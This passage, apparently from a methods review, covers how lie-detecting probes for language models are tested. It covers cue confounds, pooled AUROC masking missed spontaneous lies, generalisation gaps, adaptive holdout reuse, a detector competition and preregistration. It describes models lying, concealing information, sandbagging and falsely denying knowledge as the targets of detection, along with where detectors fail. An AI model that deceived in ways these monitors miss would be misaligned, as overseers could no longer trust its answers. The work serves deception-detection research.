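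On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes rank the answers backwards. This would follow from Jayabahu's argument if, in the probes' training data, the true answers were usually also the ones the model was supposed to give. But compliance can't fully explain the persona results. The DolusChat probe has the worst compliance score, 0.032, yet reaches 0.901 under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe passes all three cue tests with scores of at least 0.990 but gets only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that more cues remain to be found.

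### A probe built for its own tests

The probe in the last row was trained on simple true and false facts, plus questions whose system prompt requires the wrong answer ("No matter the question, always answer with No"). In those questions, the false answer follows the instruction and is also more probable than the true one. Von Klinski and colleagues added these questions to remove the likelihood and compliance cues, so the perfect scores on those two tests mainly show that the fix worked on the problems it targeted. They say these scores are unsurprising.

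They also compared versions of the probe on the same five tests. Reading the end-of-turn token instead of the last word of the statement raised the first persona score from 0.628 to 0.900, and adding the forced wrong answers brought it to about 0.98. If they kept each change because it improved these scores, they were using the tests to select the probe. However, they chose the layer using held-out training data, so the tests did not affect that choice.

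The resulting optimistic bias is probably small, because there were only a few versions and the forced wrong answers raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 on 400 examples, which can't be luck. A greater concern is that the winner's designers knew which cues the tests would contain, while the builders of the other probes did not. The ranking may therefore not hold for a cue that nobody has thought of yet.

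The persona tests provide more independent evidence, because the training data contain no personas and the forced wrong answers were not designed to target the persona-belief cue. The probe still averages at least 0.900 in both tests on all three models. Its weakest result is 0.693, on the fictional British wizard with Gemma 3 27B. On that model, the DolusChat probe does better under the shared prompt, at 0.934 against 0.900. A fair comparison would freeze all ten probes and have another team write the next test.

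### What a pooled score hides

The same score can describe two very different results on DolusChat, a dataset in which an assistant either discloses or conceals sensitive information. In their work on preference learning, Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models write their own replies to DolusChat prompts. The researchers' detectors reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

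Most of the deceptive replies followed an added instruction to deceive. Only 271 of 2,979 on the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 on the larger one were spontaneous. The researchers calculated how often a deceptive reply scored above the truthful reply to the same prompt. For instructed deception, this proportion was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous deception, it was 0.61 and 0.72 when the detector had trained on the model's own replies, and 0.54 and 0.53 when it had trained on the original dataset. At the working threshold, the detectors flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger.

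When every kind of lie faces the same honest answers, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average,

*A* = Σ_k *w*_k *A*_k,

where *w*_k is the share of lies of kind *k* and *A*_k is the AUROC on that kind. Spontaneous lies make up 4.2% of the total on the larger model. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and useless on spontaneous ones would score 0.958 + 0.042 × 0.5, or 0.979, about what the researchers reported. Even complete reversal on the spontaneous lies would cost only 0.042.

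Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies are subtle. Many mislead by omission or euphemism, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply does. In one pair about a smuggled bomb, the truthful and deceptive replies describe the incident in nearly the same words. Some of the missed lies may be mislabelled, but subtle, unprompted lies are the ones an auditor most needs to catch.

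Pooling different kinds of lie affects scores on other benchmarks too. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.943 for a detector tested on false claims, concealment and evasive answers together. They note that false claims dominate the positive examples, so the score depends mostly on how well the detector catches those. Reporting a separate score for each kind, with its number of lies, avoids this problem.

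### Measuring three gaps

To find out why a detector's score fell, a builder can freeze its layer, weights, sign and token window and score it on three new sets of answers:

1. **New answers from the same scenarios.** The model, prompts and stories stay the same, but the questions are new. The fall from the reported score measures selection luck, along with any memorising of particular questions.
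2. **New scenarios with the same kind of lie.** If the first set had instructed lies about trivia, this one has instructed lies about trivia with new prompts, templates and styles. The further fall measures reliance on the original scenarios.
3. **New kinds of lie.** The last fall measures distribution shift.

If *R* is the reported score and *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are the scores on the three sets, then

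*R* − *T*₃ = (*R* − *T*₁) + (*T*₁ − *T*₂) + (*T*₂ − *T*₃).

Suppose a probe has a reported AUROC of 0.95 but scores 0.91 on fresh examples from the original scenarios, 0.84 on new scenarios and 0.62 on new kinds of lie. Selection accounts for 0.04 of the total fall of 0.33, the change of scenarios for 0.07 and the new kinds of lie for 0.22. Someone who ran only the last test might attribute the whole fall to choosing a layer that happened to score well in validation.

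The first gap is hard to measure from a single project. With 25 lies and 25 honest answers, the standard error of a single score is about as large as the bias in the example. Nested cross-validation, or repeating the whole search on many random splits, gives a better estimate of the average bias. How precisely the other two gaps can be measured depends mostly on how many scenarios and kinds of lie the tests include.

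The third step also needs a check on whether the new lies are detectable at all. The builder can train a second probe on part of the new set and test it on the rest. If that probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the activations distinguish lies from honest responses, though possibly through a cue such as topic. If the new lies differ in more than one way, a control like Cooney and colleagues' prompted version of a trained behaviour can separate the effects of those differences.

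The published studies each leave out part of this sequence. In the table, a dash marks a missing step.

| Detector | New answers, same scenarios | New scenarios, same kind | New kinds of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on five small models | 0.88–0.91 | – | 0.468 |
| Fine-tuned models, Hopkins and colleagues | 0.95 | – | 0.70–0.75 |
| Probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* | 0.99 | – | 0.67 |
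| Single-dataset probes, Al Zami and colleagues | 0.983 | – | 0.732 |
| Instruction-trained probe, Al Zami and colleagues | – | 0.971 | 0.778 |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, Cooney and colleagues | – | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The placement is approximate. For example, the 0.971 comes from 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that Llama gave under system prompts the researchers had used nowhere else. The 0.778 is an average over five datasets, one of which also contains instructed lies.

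None of these studies reports the first gap, between the score on the selection set and the score on new answers. It is probably small here, because most of the researchers searched little, tuned on separate data or tested on large samples. The scores in the table fall by 0.16 to more than 0.4, so shift explains most of the fall in these studies. But optimistic bias could be larger in a small study with a large search. Choosing the best of 80 equally good layers on 50 answers, for example, would make a true AUROC of 0.90 look like about 0.97, an increase nearly half as large as the smallest fall in the table.

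The results in the first four rows also don't separate the effect of new scenarios from the effect of new kinds of lie. The fall from 0.95 to below 0.75 in Hopkins and colleagues' results might come largely from unfamiliar prompts and formats. The successful transfer between two kinds of ability denial is weak evidence for this. Researchers who have several settings for each type of lie could check by holding out one setting of every type used in training.

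## Reusing a holdout: leaderboards and the reusable-holdout algorithm

When a detector fails on new scenarios, its builder will usually change it and test it again on the same data. The second score is less trustworthy than the first because the test data have now influenced the detector. Testing on the same holdout repeatedly, with earlier results shaping later detectors, is called adaptive reuse, and it is normal practice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that researchers use holdouts to tune settings, select features, decide when to stop training and climb competition leaderboards.

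A large search is much easier to correct for if the builder fixes it in advance. Suppose the builder writes down *k* detectors before looking at a holdout of *n* independent answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every measured accuracy is then within

√(ln(2*k*/β) / (2*n*))

of the true one. For 290 detectors, 400 answers and β = 0.05, the margin is ±0.11. It is narrower for good detectors, about ±0.06 at an accuracy of 0.9. Ten times as many detectors would widen the ±0.11 only to ±0.12, because *k* appears inside a logarithm. But the formula assumes that the list of detectors doesn't depend on the holdout, and that assumption fails as soon as the score of one detector influences the design of the next.

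### How 290 coin-tossers reach 75%

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much difference this makes. Here is a version for a holdout of 200 lies and 200 honest answers.

The builder submits 290 detectors that label every answer by coin toss. Their accuracies on the holdout differ from 50% by about two percentage points on average. The builder keeps the detectors that score above 50% and reverses the verdicts of those that score below, which brings their average accuracy on the holdout to about 52%. The builder then takes a majority vote. Counting a correct vote as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the votes on a typical answer sum to about 11.6, with a standard deviation of 17. The majority is therefore right on about Φ(11.6/17) = 75% of the holdout, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, but on only about half of new answers.

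The general formula is Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*))). The table compares it with the expected best score when the builder only picks a winner from a fixed list.

| Useless detectors tried on 400 answers | Best single one | Majority vote after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 55% | 58% |
| 100 | 56% | 66% |
| 290 | 57% | 75% |
| 1,344 | 58% | 93% |

The last row is the number of submissions that someone could make in four weeks at one every 30 minutes.

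The vote scores so much higher because the feedback lets the builder choose among 2^290 possible combinations of the 290 detectors. Honest builders don't submit coin tosses, but many keep each change that raises the validation score, drop each one that lowers it, and combine the changes they kept. If most of the changes make no real difference, this inflates the validation score in the same way as the attack, but more slowly.

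### Thresholdout, line by line

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the builder's access to the holdout. The builder can use the training data freely but can use the holdout only by submitting queries to the algorithm. A query is a rule that gives each example a number between 0 and 1. For example, a query can give 1 to each example the detector classifies correctly and 0 to the rest, so that the average is the detector's accuracy.

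Thresholdout takes a training set, a holdout, a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*. Write Lap(*b*) for a random draw from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has an average size of *b*. The steps are:

1. Draw γ from Lap(2σ) and set the working threshold to *T* + γ.
2. Receive a query. If the budget is below 1, refuse to answer.
3. Calculate the query's average on the training set and on the holdout, and draw η from Lap(4σ).
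4. If the two averages differ by no more than the working threshold plus η, return the training average. The budget stays the same.
5. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus a draw from Lap(σ). Reduce the budget by 1 and draw a new γ for the working threshold.
6. Go back to step 2.

(The paper's introduction has the training average in step 5, evidently a slip, since the builder already knows that number.)

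An invented example with *T* = 0.04 and a budget of 2 shows what the builder sees.

| Detector | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Threshold plus noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Layer 30 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Layer 30, new prompts | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.041 | 0.835 | 1 |
| Three layers combined | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.826 | 0 |
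| Any other | | | | none | 0 |

For the first two detectors, the builder learns only that the training score is close enough, which reveals very little about the holdout. The noise in the comparison stops the builder from working out the exact holdout score by submitting slightly different detectors until the answer changes. The budget limits how often the builder gets a number from the holdout. When the budget runs out, the builder needs new data.

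If the holdout is large enough, the algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, every answer it gives before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the true value on new data. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries but roughly with the square root of the budget, so extra queries require little extra data unless the detectors being tested have overfitted. According to Dwork and colleagues, the number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout if the number of times the builder overfits is at most quadratic in it.

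### Ten thousand useless features

The experiments with Thresholdout used synthetic data, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 features. In the first, the labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

A simulated analyst measured each feature's correlation with the label in the training set and the holdout, and kept the features whose correlations had the same sign and exceeded a cut-off in both. From these, the analyst took up to 500 with the strongest training correlations and built a classifier by adding them together, each with the sign of its correlation. Although every feature had been confirmed on held-out data, the classifier's accuracy was still inflated, at over 63% on both the training set and the holdout.

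A short calculation reproduces the figure. With 10,000 examples, the correlation of a useless feature has a standard error of 0.01. If the cut-off is one standard error, a useless feature has a 5% chance (2 × 0.159²) of passing in both sets with the same sign, so about 500 features survive. Their correlations on the holdout average 0.015. A classifier that adds up 500 such features has an accuracy of Φ(500 × 0.015/√500), or about 63%.

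When the analyst queried the holdout through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%. A feature's correlations in the training and holdout sets rarely differ by more than 0.04, so Thresholdout mostly returned her training correlations, and she selected features on the training data alone. The resulting classifier scored well on the training set but at chance on the holdout. The gap between the two accuracies was far above the threshold, so Thresholdout returned the holdout accuracy.

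In the second experiment, 20 of the features carried a weak signal, each shifted by 0.06 of a standard deviation towards the label. A classifier that used exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier.

### The Ladder and the Generic Holdout

The Ladder is a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard keeps each team's best score so far and updates it only if a new entry beats it by at least a fixed step. If it does, the team sees the new score rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again. Most coin-toss entries therefore produce no feedback that the voting attack could use. A second version has no fixed step and instead requires the improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the two entries.

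Blum and Hardt proved a bound on the error of such a leaderboard that is proportional to (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 290 submissions and 400 answers, that expression is 0.31 before multiplying by the constant, so the bound is too loose to be useful at this size. The rule may still work well in practice, since real competitors aren't trying to reconstruct the labels.

*The Generic Holdout* (Preetum Nakkiran and Jarosław Błasiok, 2018) describes a method that reveals even less about the holdout. The builder explores one part of the data freely. When a detector seems ready, the builder learns only whether it reaches a pass mark on the holdout.

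This makes an adaptive search as safe as a fixed one until the first yes. As long as every result has been no, someone who knew the exploration data and the builder's habits could have listed the whole sequence of detectors beforehand. The formula for a fixed list therefore applies, and 290 attempts on 400 answers have a margin of ±0.11.

The pass mark can be more precise than that margin suggests. If the builder wants to claim an accuracy above 0.80 after testing one detector once on 400 answers, a pass mark of about 0.83 keeps the risk of a false claim at 5%. Keeping the same risk over up to 290 attempts requires a pass mark of about 0.87, only four percentage points higher.

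With only a yes or no from the holdout, the builder can't tell whether a failed detector narrowly missed the 0.80 threshold or ranked the answers backwards. If the detector passes, the builder can report only that it scored above 0.80, not an estimate of its score.

SparseValidate, a related algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, answers yes/no questions about any property of the holdout and relies on one answer being rare. If the rare answer can occur up to five times in 290 questions, the builder could have reached around 800 billion different questions, depending on when it occurred. Substituting that number for *k* widens the margin from ±0.11 to ±0.20. If both answers are about equally common, as in the coin-toss attack, there are up to 2^290 possible sequences of answers, and the margin is too wide to offer any protection.

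### Does Thresholdout suit probes?

Thresholdout as published would work poorly for most probes. A probe with several thousand weights and a few hundred training examples usually classifies its training set perfectly. If its true accuracy is 0.85, its training and holdout accuracy differ by about 0.15. That is well above any sensible threshold, so testing each probe uses up one unit of the budget, whether or not the builder has overfitted anything. With a budget of ten, the builder would get no more answers after testing ten layers.

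The builder can avoid this by comparing two held-out sets. The builder trains the probe on one set of answers, selects probes on a second, fully visible set, and uses Thresholdout to compare the second set with a third, hidden one. Thresholdout's guarantee still holds, because it doesn't require the comparison set to be the probe's training data. A new probe's scores on the visible and hidden sets then differ only by sampling noise, and a larger gap suggests that the builder has overfitted the visible set.

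But 400 answers are too few to split this way. With 200 in each set and a true accuracy of 0.9, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.03, so the threshold must be at least 0.06 to keep ordinary noise from using up the budget. Choosing the best of 80 equally good, independent probes on the open set would inflate its score by about 0.05. That is below the threshold, so Thresholdout would usually return the inflated score.

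The noise causes a worse problem if the builder wants the formal guarantee, which comes from differential privacy. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. If the builder sees the holdout only through such an algorithm, the query they choose will score, on average, at most e^ε − 1 higher on the holdout than on new data.

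For Thresholdout, ε = 2*B*/(σ*n*). To keep the bias below about 0.10 with 400 answers and a budget of only 1, σ has to be 2/(0.1 × 400), or 0.05. The noise in each comparison then has an average size of 4σ, or 0.2, which would hide any gap the builder cares about. With 40,000 independent answers and a budget of 10, σ could be 0.005 and the comparison noise 0.02. Few lie-detection datasets are that large, and those that are contain many related answers. These calculations assume the worst case, so less noise may still help in practice, as it did in the synthetic experiment. However, that experiment had 10,000 independent examples on each side.

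Thresholdout is designed for averages over single examples, but AUROC is an average over pairs of answers. The builder can get around this by randomly matching each lie with a different honest answer before testing starts. The share of matched pairs in which the lie scores higher is a simple average, and its expected value is the AUROC. This estimate is noisier than one that uses every possible pair. With 200 matched pairs and a true AUROC of 0.9, its standard error is 0.021, against 0.016 when the builder uses all 40,000 pairs.

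The builder can instead keep the full AUROC and add more noise. With 200 lies and 200 honest answers, changing one answer can move the AUROC by up to 1/200, twice as much as it can move an accuracy based on all 400. Raef Bassily and colleagues extended the link between privacy and generalisation to statistics such as AUROC. The fixed-list formula also has a version for AUROC, in which *n* is the number of lies or the number of honest answers, whichever is smaller. For 290 detectors, it gives ±0.15.

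For a builder with a few hundred answers, the Generic Holdout seems the best choice of the four. It needs no added noise, doesn't depend on the training score, and works with AUROC. With 200 lies, 200 honest answers and up to 290 attempts, the builder would need a holdout score of about 0.88 to claim an AUROC above 0.80.

### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, teams of researchers ran the risk described above for a month as they competed to build the best lie detector in Aletheia's Quest. The contest was led by Cadenza Labs, the group behind Liars' Bench, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs large models for researchers. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted entries. The black-box track was for detectors that only read the model's output and question it, and the white-box track was for detectors that can also use its activations.

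Teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, each covering three models. EleutherAI, a research group that led both tracks for most of the month, reports that two researchers produced about 290 detector modules, with coding agents doing much of the work in parallel. They describe most of their submissions as diagnostic tests of hypotheses they had written down beforehand, and they used each informative result to update their leading method. This was disciplined research, but it still reused the validation datasets adaptively.

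The group's balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 in the first week to 0.87 after 26 submissions, and to 0.89 in the third week. The leaderboard also let teams learn from each other's scores. In the first week, a rival's black-box entry scored 0.90, which persuaded EleutherAI to concentrate on black-box methods. The organisers later disqualified that entry for using a stronger judge model than the rules allowed, after it had already influenced EleutherAI's research.

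After the third week, the leaderboard switched from balanced accuracy to AUROC. The organisers had announced the final metric before the start, so the switch was not a way of choosing the winner. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the competition's official page, detectors would be ranked by average AUROC on held-out datasets. The switch changed how hard the validation sets looked. On Iris, the organisers' baseline, a judge model reading the transcript, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 but an AUROC of 0.96, which left little room to improve on AUROC.

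EleutherAI finished with a validation AUROC of 0.945 in the white-box track and 0.926 in the black-box track. A team called SAIN overtook it in both on the last day, after a rapid series of small improvements, with roughly 0.97 and 0.95.

### How much of 0.945 could be luck?

Each dataset that detectors scored had 400 rows. The validation score was an average over six combinations of dataset and model. The balanced accuracies EleutherAI lists for these combinations are all multiples of 0.0025, allowing for rounding, which is what 200 lies and 200 honest answers per combination would produce. The leaderboard therefore probably used 2,400 rows in total.

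Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives the 0.945 a standard error of about 0.005. If all 290 modules had been equally good, independent and submitted to the leaderboard, the best would have looked about 0.014 better than it was. For 26 submissions, the figure is 0.010. These estimates omit the extra inflation from combining lucky changes, but they also overstate inflation by ignoring that many modules were variants of one another and that some really were better. Inflation of about 0.01 seems a reasonable guess.

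The gap of 0.025 between SAIN and EleutherAI is about four standard errors, too large for luck on the final day to explain, but luck could explain a difference of a few thousandths. EleutherAI found that two submissions could be that close on the leaderboard and still behave very differently on a kind of lie that neither had seen, so it stopped relying on the leaderboard to choose between them. Instead, it built its own test collection of 6,168 rows from 28 sources, including knowledge denials, secret-keeping, sandbagging and hallucinations.

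The Ladder would have hidden those small differences from the start. If two detectors disagree on 10% of 2,400 rows, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.006. The second version of the Ladder would show no change for an improvement smaller than that.

Thresholdout would have been much less useful here. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes on the organisers' development data, and these often had encouraging scores there but scored near or below chance on the leaderboard. Each of those failures would have used up some of Thresholdout's budget, even though the cause was a change in the kind of lie and not overfitting to the holdout. The leaderboard feedback was valuable because it revealed so much, and it is partly why the final white-box entry used only one probe, and only for transcripts that involved tools and in which the judge found no factual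 claim to check.

### Ten hidden test sets

The organisers decided the final ranking on ten datasets that no team had seen. The datasets contain 2,228 answers in total, with 154 to 400 in each. Al Zami and colleagues later scored their own frozen detector on these datasets. They list the best white-box result for eight of the ten and give the overall winner's average on those eight as 0.868.

The organisers don't name the winner, so we can't calculate exactly how far its score fell. But no team's final validation score was above roughly 0.97, so if the winner was on the leaderboard, its score fell by at most about 0.10. Selection luck of 0.01 would explain a tenth of that. Most of the rest must be distribution shift, some of which the organisers intended. They had commissioned datasets from nine independent teams and told competitors that detectors should work across lying scenarios and models.

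One dataset accounts for a good part of the loss. On lies from Blood on the Clocktower, a game of bluffing and deduction, the best of 30 entries had an AUROC of only 0.610. The winner scored no higher than that, so it must have averaged at least 0.905 on the other seven datasets. Since every entry did badly on this dataset, it is unlikely that the cause was each team separately overfitting the validation data.

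In the validation scores, EleutherAI's white-box detector similarly averaged 0.987 on Iris but 0.903 on Notus, although it had received equal feedback on both. A score can evidently drop by 0.08 from one dataset to another even when reuse is the same.

Choosing the best team's entry separately for each hidden dataset is another case of oracle selection. It would give an average of 0.901, which is 0.033 higher than the winner's average.

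A table of every team's validation and test scores would allow a better estimate of adaptive overfitting. If reuse was the problem, scores should have dropped more from validation to test for teams that submitted more often, whereas a shift in the data should affect similar methods about equally, regardless of how often teams submitted. To separate the two effects cleanly, the organisers would also need a fresh sample from Iris and Notus themselves.

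### Why Kaggle and ImageNet held up

Large studies of test-set reuse have found much less overfitting than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on a public part of the test data and ranks them on a private part. The two scores usually agreed closely, even after thousands of submissions.

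Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. If the progress had come from overfitting the old test, the latest models should have gained less on the new one. The drop came mostly from distribution shift. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though they had tried to copy the original collection procedure.

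These results are good evidence that ordinary competitors behave nothing like the coin-toss attacker. They are weaker evidence about lie detectors, for several reasons.

The size of the test set matters most. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images and CIFAR-10's has 10,000. An accuracy of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.0013 on 50,000 independent examples and 0.015 on 400, so chance variation is more than ten times as large on the smaller set. The difference is larger still if the 400 answers come from a handful of templates. The clearest exceptions in the Kaggle study also tended to involve small test sets or non-random splits.

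Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt showed in 2019 that a test set with more classes is harder to overfit through repeated queries. A lie detector has only two classes, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet. A random guess about a binary label is right half the time, so a score provides more information about the hidden labels than it would with more classes.

Detector builders can also search faster than Kaggle teams. Kaggle usually limits a team to a few submissions a day, while Aletheia's Quest allowed 48. Coding agents now let two people try hundreds of detectors in a month, and builders who work alone on a public dataset can test on it as often as they like.

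However, Horia Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the optimistic bias from choosing the best one on a reused test set. The same holds for probes on neighbouring layers.

Aletheia's Quest falls between these cases. With 2,400 validation rows and strong detectors, its scores could have been inflated by perhaps 0.01, which is as small as the Kaggle results would suggest. If a builder made the same 290 attempts on a single set of 50 answers, with true AUROCs around 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.06 instead of 0.005.

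## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Al Zami and colleagues tested their detector on eight hidden datasets from Aletheia's Quest. Its AUROC averaged 0.657 across all eight and 0.822 across its best four. They could have reported only those four without breaking any rule about holdouts, because each score was fair and the test answers had played no part in training or selection.

Preregistration prevents this kind of choice. Researchers write down how they will analyse and report their results before they see them, and post the plan somewhere that records the date.

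### Choices that a clean holdout leaves open

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) lists decisions that researchers can still adjust to suit their results even when they split their data correctly, such as what to predict, which data to filter out, which metric to report and which methods to compare against. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which makes the comparison unfair even if every score comes from held-out data.

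One example is predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the near-perfect accuracy.

Builders of lie detectors have the same freedom. When models falsely denied hazardous knowledge, one probe ranked the lies well but caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold. Unless the builder committed to a metric beforehand, readers can't know whether the published one was planned or was chosen because it gave the better result.

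### A plan for a lie detector

Hofman and colleagues suggest filing a plan in two stages, one before training and one before testing. For a lie detector, the builder could fix the question, data and measures in the first document, then add the chosen probe's layer, weights and threshold in the second. Before filing, the builder may look at the data, for example to check for empty answers, but not at how the features relate to the labels, such as which layer separates lies from honest answers.

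Here is a short plan for an imaginary probe.

| Item | What the builder commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B detects instructed lies in scenarios it was not trained on |
| Test data | 40 new scenarios by a writer who has not seen any probe results, with five lies and five honest answers from each |
| Labels | A lie contradicts what the model says in at least nine of ten neutral conversations; labellers don't see probe scores |
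| Grouping | Answers from one scenario stay together in every split and every bootstrap draw |
| Candidates | Difference-of-means probes at layers 20, 30, 40 and 50, with two pairs of training prompts, averaged over the whole answer |
| Selection rule | Highest cross-validated AUROC on 30 development scenarios; among probes within 0.01 of the best, the one nearest layer 40, then the one with the shorter prompts |
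| Sign | High scores mean lying, whatever the results |
| Threshold | The 13th highest score on honest answers to 2,000 separate prompts |
| Pipeline check | If the chosen probe scores below 0.80 on the development scenarios, stop without opening the test data and report the failure |
| Primary measure | AUROC on all 400 test answers, with a 95% interval from resampling scenarios |
| Secondary measures | Share of lies caught and honest answers flagged at the threshold; AUROC of a text-reading judge with a fixed prompt |
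| Failure | The lower end of the interval is 0.75 or less |
| Exclusions | Empty answers and refusals, identified from the text before scoring; report the result with and without them |
| Departures | List every change to the plan and, where possible, the result without it |

The builder should also check that the test is large enough. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, these 400 answers carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 would then pass roughly four times in five. If that pass rate seems too low, adding scenarios will help more than adding answers to existing scenarios.

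A builder who wants to keep the plan private until publication can post its hash instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different string. Once the builder releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. The hash contains no date, so the builder has to post it somewhere with a reliable time stamp.

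*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes a table of frozen plans with their dates, hashes and outcomes. The table lists a null result and a test that the researchers planned but did not run, both of which could easily have been left out. But for some plans it gives only the first eight characters of the hash. Eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone could alter a plan and then keep making small changes, such as adding spaces, until its hash began with the same eight characters. This would probably take minutes on an ordinary computer, but publishing the full hash prevents it.

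### Sixteenth place instead of third

Al Zami and colleagues fixed their competition protocol and recorded its hash before reading any test data. Their main condition used the expanded role-play direction plus the knowledge direction, at each model's middle layer, and excluded the model's written reasoning. They also listed secondary conditions with other choices.

| Detector | Reasoning | Mean AUROC | Rank among 30 entries |
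|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play + knowledge (main condition) | Left out | 0.657 | 16th |
| Role-play + knowledge | Kept | 0.758 | 7th |
| Role-play alone | Left out | 0.705 | 11th |
| Role-play alone | Kept | 0.799 | 3rd |
| Instruction-trained probe, for comparison | Left out | 0.784 | 5th |

Without the frozen protocol, the same experiments could have led to a paper reporting a third-place detector. The difference of 0.142 between third and sixteenth place is too large to be sampling luck, since the 95% interval around 0.657 runs only from 0.633 to 0.680. Role-play alone with the reasoning kept may be the better detector for these models. But the researchers could identify it as the best only from the test scores, so it needs testing on new data.

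The protocol also made it harder to drop inconvenient data. One dataset, Echoblast, came from a fine-tuned model and failed a planned check because the answers in its development data looked like those of the original model. The researchers could have cited this as a defensible reason to drop Echoblast. The detector's AUROC there was only 0.189, so dropping it would have raised the average from 0.657 to 0.724. They kept the dataset based on its test replies and reported the decision as a deviation. Their other deviation was to shorten long game transcripts sooner than the protocol allowed.

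A separate preregistered study tested whether more varied role-play questions would improve the role-play direction. Adding varied questions did no better than adding the same number of questions like the originals. Pooling all 150 questions gave a lower average AUROC (0.881) than the best single group (0.911).

The researchers used all 150 questions in the final confirmation run because they had decided in advance to break ties by choosing the largest set. With the knowledge direction added, four sets of questions had scored within 0.003 of one another, which counted as a tie. In the final run, the 150-question detector scored 0.006 higher than the 30-question version on held-out lies but 0.024 lower on the model trained to hide the user's gender. The rule may not have picked the best set, but it stopped the researchers from choosing whichever one did better in the final run.

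Al Zami and colleagues share their plans only on request, so readers must ask for the original protocol before they can check the list of deviations against it.

### Freezing the last four tokens

The analyst who reworded the sandbagging answers also used a frozen protocol. The exploratory work was on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and a selection rule applied to the Llama results picked a window of the last four tokens. The analyst then fixed one primary measure for a third model, Llama 3.2 3B. This was the AUROC change caused by the fixed sentence when the probe averages the whole answer, minus the change when it averages only the last four tokens:

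(0.428 − 0.221) − (0.385 − 0.577) ≈ 0.40.

The unrounded difference was 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. Fixing the measure in advance mattered because the exploratory results had varied. On Gemma, for example, the rewording barely changed the AUROC for the whole answer. Someone who could choose the model, window and wording after seeing the results would have had several chances to find a large effect.

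However, the analyst had already used the third model in the earlier transfer study, so one of the four AUROCs in the formula (0.221) was known before the protocol was frozen. The model is also from the same family as the one used to choose the window, and the test answers came from the same released collection. A quirk of that collection could have affected both the choice of window and its confirmation. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference of 0.40 with 912 answers, but the effect could be specific to these answers or to Llama models.

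The analyst later found that the code had mistakenly treated the continuation of some training replies as a new message. Correcting this changed the difference from 0.400 to 0.395. The analyst kept the planned result and published the corrected figure as a separate check.

### Missing a floor of 0.94

In the earlier transfer study, the same analyst had set a minimum AUROC of 0.94 for probes trained and tested on the role-play dialogues. Because the score depended heavily on the random split, the analyst switched to five-fold cross-validation, which gave 0.9365 on Llama 3.1 8B. The analyst disclosed both the switch and the narrow miss but continued, on the grounds that AUROC rose with model size in the Llama family, from 0.863 to 0.908 to 0.936, which suggested that the code wasn't completely broken.

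Switching to cross-validation was sensible, and the analyst did it before calculating any transfer results. But a minimum score is of little use unless the plan also specifies the split, because with a single split the probe could have passed or failed depending on the seed.

The floor was also too precise for the amount of data. With 203 deceptive and 84 honest dialogues, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.013, nearly four times the miss. A probe with a true AUROC of exactly 0.94 would fail about half the time. The analyst also had to decide whether to continue after a near miss, having already seen the score. A plan should settle this in advance, for example by requiring the builder to stop or to label all later results as exploratory.

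### Does committing in advance change results?

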